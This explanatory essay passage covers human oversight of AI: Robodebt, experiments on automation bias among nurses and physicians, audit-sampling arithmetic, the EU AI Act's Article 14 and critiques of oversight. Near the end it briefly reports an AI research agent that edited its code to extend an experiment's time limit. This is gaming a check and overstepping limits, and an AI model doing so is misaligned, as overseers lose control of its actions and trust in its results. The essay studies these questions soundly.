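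Appeals did not stop the error either. From 2017, some tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. But each ruling cancelled only the debt before the tribunal, and the rulings were not public. The government did not appeal them to a higher body, whose decision could have affected everyone. The officials who could see the pattern of wrong debts had reasons not to act on it.

In November 2019, the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In 2021, the same court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The rule was technically simple to correct, as the theory of systematic errors would suggest, but more than three years passed before anyone with the power to correct it accepted that it was wrong.

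## Experiments on people checking AI, and ways of arranging the checks

Tribunals reviewed Robodebt one debt at a time, and many organisations check AI similarly, with a person who accepts or changes each output. In experiments, people usually do better with an AI's advice than without it. But when the AI is more accurate than the person, the pair tends to do worse than the AI alone. Checking cases one by one is also a poor way to find a mistake that an AI keeps repeating.

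### The pair compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, so its results could be used to test for complementarity, meaning that the pair does better than the better of the two alone. The table gives each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

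| Comparison | Average effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating text, images and the like | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

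The comparison is slightly biased against the pair, because luck tends to inflate the better of two measured scores. Results also varied widely between experiments, but chance is unlikely to explain the large difference between tasks on which the AI was better and tasks on which people were better.

One research team produced both results with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

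A short calculation shows how good they have to be. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its wrong answers that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Then:

pair's accuracy = a + (1 − a) × c − a × s

A person and an AI together are more accurate than the AI alone only if c / s is greater than a / (1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the chance that the person corrects a wrong answer, and s is the chance that the person spoils a right one. For an AI that is right 73% of the time, the person must be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 90% accuracy the factor is nine, and at 99% it is 99. This is the base-rate problem again, with the AI's mistakes as the rare events. If the AI improves but the person's checking does not, the checks will eventually lower accuracy.

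However, the calculation counts all errors equally. A reviewer who wrongly blocks many of an AI agent's harmless commands may still be worth having if she stops one that would have deleted a company's records.

Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them an explanation, made no significant difference in these experiments. More than 95% of the systems left the final decision to a person. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the AI and others to people in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the range of −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to tell whether dividing the work is better.

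### Right advice and wrong advice

An average over many cases can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) measured its effect on 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant examined the records of ten past intensive-care patients and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Participants worked without AI, with the AI's predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with its notes on the relevant data, or with both.

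*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports that nurses did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. With the misleading predictions, they consistently rated emergencies as non-emergencies and the reverse, including in some cases that nurses without AI found easy. The nurses and the algorithm had complementary strengths in theory, but the nurses lost theirs once they saw the algorithm's prediction.

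The notes helped little, even when they pointed away from a wrong prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo attributes this to the prediction, a solid red bar on the screen, overwhelming everything else. A plainer display might have had a weaker effect, and most participants were undergraduates.

Suppose that an AI gives its best kind of prediction for nine patients in ten and its worst kind for the tenth. At the midpoint of each range, performance improves by 60% in nine cases and falls by 108% in one, an average gain of about 43%. A hospital that tracked only the average would see an improvement and miss that its nurses were misjudging one patient in ten.

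Fluent explanations can make the problem worse for people without training. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions. The tool's explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians didn't show this pattern.

Experts can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* gave five cardiologists 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Without AI, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of severe stenosis, but the cardiologists' error rate fell only slightly when they used it. Most errors were in cases where the pressure difference across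 the valve was low, which can make the narrowing look less serious than it is.

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, considers this kind of error typical. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore an AI's advice when they would gain most from it. The nurses made a different error by following the AI on cases they would have judged correctly by themselves. People in both studies had trouble telling which advice was good, so a general instruction to trust the AI more, or less, is unlikely to help.

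### Physicians and an AI that kept getting worse

The nurses saw good and bad predictions side by side, but in practice an AI may work well for months and then deteriorate. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice such a change in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 physicians in their first years of practice and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

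The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, they had edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half classified the sound unaided, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs. Psychologists call this second arrangement cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a case before they can rely on the AI.

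Participants using the AI were right 81% of the time in the first block, below the AI's own 90%, and 58% of the time in the last. From the second block onwards they did better than the AI, so they were rejecting some of its errors. But they did worse than participants who had not yet seen its answer, whose accuracy stayed steady. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

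Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and there was no overall difference between the groups. It is better evidence that judging first is not a dependable safeguard, because participants often gave up their own independent answers.

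The reason may be that participants lost confidence in their own unaided answers. Their confidence ratings fell over the session, although those answers stayed as accurate as before, and fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement with it as a sign of their own weakness. Schlicker and colleagues call this interpretation tentative. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could also have lowered confidence.

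Experience made no difference to the results. A real fault would probably be subtler than an AI that is wrong every time, which would make it harder to notice. But real physicians have a patient in front of them and other information to draw on, which would make it easier. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often hospital staff would miss a failing system.

The unaided answers could still be useful in another way. Suppose a physician judging alone is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. She will disagree with the AI whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

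| AI's accuracy | Disagreements expected in 10 cases | Disagreements expected in 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 | 52 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 88 |
| 50% | 5 | 100 |
| 0% | 8 | 160 |

One physician could put four disagreements in ten down to chance. A hospital that pooled 200 judgements would expect about 52 disagreements while the AI was working normally, with a standard deviation of about six, so 88 would be far too many to put down to chance. The experiment did not include such a count, but counting would make use of what the physicians knew without requiring any one of them to overrule a machine with a reputation for accuracy.

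### Errors that look normal one at a time

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from several disciplines, distinguishes real-time from systemic oversight. In real-time oversight, someone stops or changes a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, someone reviews aggregate results over days or weeks, such as the number of disagreements across a hospital, and retrains or redesigns the system. The framework adds a layer of compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties.

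The kind of error determines which of these arrangements can work. Case-by-case review suits an isolated mistake that is visible in the case itself, such as the scores in Allegheny that did not match a family's file. It is less suited to a repeated mistake, because each instance may look normal.

Suppose the invented bank handles 70,000 payments a week, of which its model expects 1% to be fraudulent. These payments include 500 first payments to newly registered building firms, where the fraud rate has risen from 1% to 3%. An analyst who checks one of these 500 will nearly always find it legitimate. The weekly total rises from about 700 frauds to 710, which is well within normal variation. But in this group, customers report 15 frauds where the model predicted five. If the model were right, a count that high would occur by chance about once in 4,400 weeks.

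To see this, someone has to compare predictions with outcomes by subgroup and over time. But a bank that tests 200 subgroups every week at the usual 5% level should expect about ten false alarms a week, so it needs a much stricter threshold, which very small groups will rarely reach. Groups that nobody thought to define will not be tested. Outcomes may also arrive late, although a sudden change in the number of alerts can give an earlier warning, as it did with the sepsis alerts when the pandemic reached American hospitals.

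Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed for this work than physicians treating patients under time pressure. Hospitals and developers are also the ones who can act on what they find. An analyst who spots one bad payment can block it, but only someone with authority over the model can change how it treats the other 499.

### How many audits it takes to find a repeated error

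Subgroup monitoring relies on outcomes that the bank learns about without investigating. The bank never learns about some outcomes this way, for example when a customer doesn't realise that a scammer has deceived her. The alternative is to have someone thoroughly investigate a random sample of cases.

Suppose that a model is always wrong about one kind of case, and that this kind makes up 2% of all cases. One random audit misses it with probability 0.98, and n audits all miss it with probability 0.98 multiplied by itself n times. So, with e for the share of cases affected:

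chance of finding at least one such error = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The chance is just under 95% with 148 audits and just over 95% with 149. The number of audits needed depends on the share of cases affected and hardly at all on how many cases the organisation handles, so 149 would be enough for ten thousand payments or ten million.

This assumes the auditor recognises the error when she sees it. If she recognises only half of such errors, the effective share is halved.

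| Share of cases with the error | Audits needed if the auditor always recognises it | Audits needed if she recognises it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If an auditor shares the model's blind spot completely, no number of audits will be enough to find the errors it causes. The auditor therefore needs information the model didn't have. To check a payment, for example, the auditor might phone the customer some weeks later.

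Random audits take a long time to find rare errors. The bank's detector misses ten frauds among the 9,415 payments it passes each day, or about 0.1%. An analyst who completes 18 audits in a shift would need about 157 working days for a 95% chance of finding one. If the bank correctly suspects that eight of the ten are among 471 first payments to new payees, auditing only those would cut this to about ten days. The suspicion could be wrong, so some audits should remain fully random.

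One discovered error also doesn't establish a pattern. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three errors of a type that occurs in 2% of cases, an organisation would need a little over 300 audits. If the errors come from a model that doesn't change, the organisation can check faster by running it on similar cases to see whether it fails again. A correction to the model then applies everywhere at once, whereas an analyst's scattered lapses can't be corrected this way. Audits can still measure how common those lapses are and whether a change in staffing or workload has helped.

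### Five arrangements and the evidence for them

Lawyers and designers often recommend that people judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, suggests that judges might have to enter their reasoning before they see a risk score, and that the system should then prompt them to reconcile any difference. The heart-sound experiment suggests that judging first may not help much on its own. In the diagnosis study by Zöller and colleagues, physicians also worked without seeing the AI's answers, but software then combined both sets of answers, and the result was more accurate. Separate judgements seem to help mainly when nobody can abandon a good one afterwards.

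**Routing by confidence** means that the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest. But a model's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar cases. The text detector that Shen and colleagues tested usually gave nearly certain scores even when it was wrong, so a reviewer would never have seen most of its mistakes under this arrangement. The Swedish breast-screening trial is more encouraging, but its AI score only determined whether one radiologist or two examined each case. Anyone who lets the AI decide high-confidence cases without human review should audit a random sample of them.

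**Fewer and better-chosen reviews.** *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of AI agents in a biology laboratory, argues for deliberate points of friction, where users stop to inspect or redirect the agent, placed so that they do not overwhelm users. The approval-prompt experiment shows what happens when users are overwhelmed, but it did not compare many prompts with few. In the invented bank, fewer reviews could stop more fraud. Its 20 analysts can give all 585 alerts about 12 minutes each, or the 360 with the highest scores a full 20 minutes each. Suppose that those 360 contain 80 of the 90 real frauds. If a full review catches 90% of frauds and a hurried one 60%, the bank stops 72 frauds by reviewing the 360 and 54 by reviewing all 585. If a hurried review catches more than 80%, the bank should review everything.

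**Planted test cases.** In the search experiments by Becker and colleagues, adding extra targets and giving feedback helped people find the ordinary targets. Planted cases also measure how well a check works, which few organisations know. If an analyst catches 35 of 50 planted frauds, her detection rate is 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. That rate applies only to the kinds of fraud the bank knows how to plant, not to new scams.

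**A second checker with different information.** Different models often fail on the same cases, and people who see an AI's answer tend to adopt it, so a second checker is more useful if it has different information from the first. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, proposes AI as a second check on people who handle laboratory hazards. If a person notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, and their errors are independent, both miss only 6%. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.41, which Shi and colleagues measured between people and a model on other tasks, both miss about 13.5%. The AI check would then cut the person's misses by about a third instead of by 70%.

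AI agents sometimes have evidence of an error but don't act on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using an AI model to read the full record of each run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The errors typically began less than a fifth of the way through the run. Wang and colleagues conclude that an independent judge reading the record could have caught most of these failures, but they did not test one. Because they examined only failed runs, their study can't show how often such a judge would interrupt a run that was going well.

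### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as systems used in hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what overseers must be able to do, which is to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

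The Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so a bank like the invented one would largely have to decide for itself how to check its fraud model.

Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. Organisations should therefore check which dates now apply to their kind of system.

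Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, given the experiments. In the heart-sound study, the system was wrong ten times in a row, and most of the physicians did not notice, even with a mismatched picture on the screen. Morey and colleagues object that Article 14 requires oversight but does not address how an AI changes the judgement of the people who oversee it.

### Whether a duty to oversee creates false assurance

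In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Green and Kak (2021) point out that organisations contradict themselves when they introduce algorithms to make up for people's weaknesses and then rely on the same people to catch the algorithms' mistakes. If the people can't do this, a rule requiring oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable without making it safer.

The overseer may also be blamed. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who thinks a lump in a patient's thyroid is harmless when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and is open to blame if the AI turns out to be right. Htin describes a similar bind for social workers, who are blamed for ignoring the score if a tragedy occurs and for following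 it if it discriminates. Such incentives push people towards accepting the AI's answer even when they doubt it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that oversight weakens the skills it depends on. People who stop doing a task lose practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may no longer sense a strategic omission. The argument is plausible, and if it is right, one-day experiments overstate what overseers can do after years in the role. But the evidence for lasting skill loss is weaker than that for automation bias, since much of it comes from self-reports and early studies of other tasks.

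Himmelreich draws the most radical conclusion: people who know their own limits should commit in advance to following the AI. In the heart-sound experiment, participants would have scored about nine percentage points more by accepting every answer while the AI was 90% accurate. When it failed completely, they would have scored zero instead of 58% by doing so. If those were the only two states, following the AI would be more accurate on average unless it failed more than about 13% of the time. The proposal is therefore stronger than it sounds, provided that another human overseer monitors aggregate results instead of single cases and can end the commitment quickly when the AI fails.

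Most critics want to reform oversight rather than abolish it. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* calls the AI Act's assumptions about human judgement doubtful but still describes oversight as a necessary safeguard. Passi and Singh argue that agents will always need oversight because failure is a normal part of how they work. An agent can go wrong when turning a goal into a plan or when carrying out the plan. When some experiments exceeded their time limit during testing of the AI Scientist, a system that automates research, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Better agents will fail less often, but Passi and Singh expect people to become complacent as a result, making the remaining failures harder to notice. They want developers to make agents easier to inspect, and organisations to give overseers enough time, authority and expertise.

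Green has proposed that public bodies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as those bodies claim. The public would then review the plan. The testing standard that Morey and colleagues recommend would supply some of that evidence. It requires measuring people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. A hospital that had tested its heart-sound AI this way would have known, before using it on patients, that it could not rely on physicians alone to catch the AI's errors.
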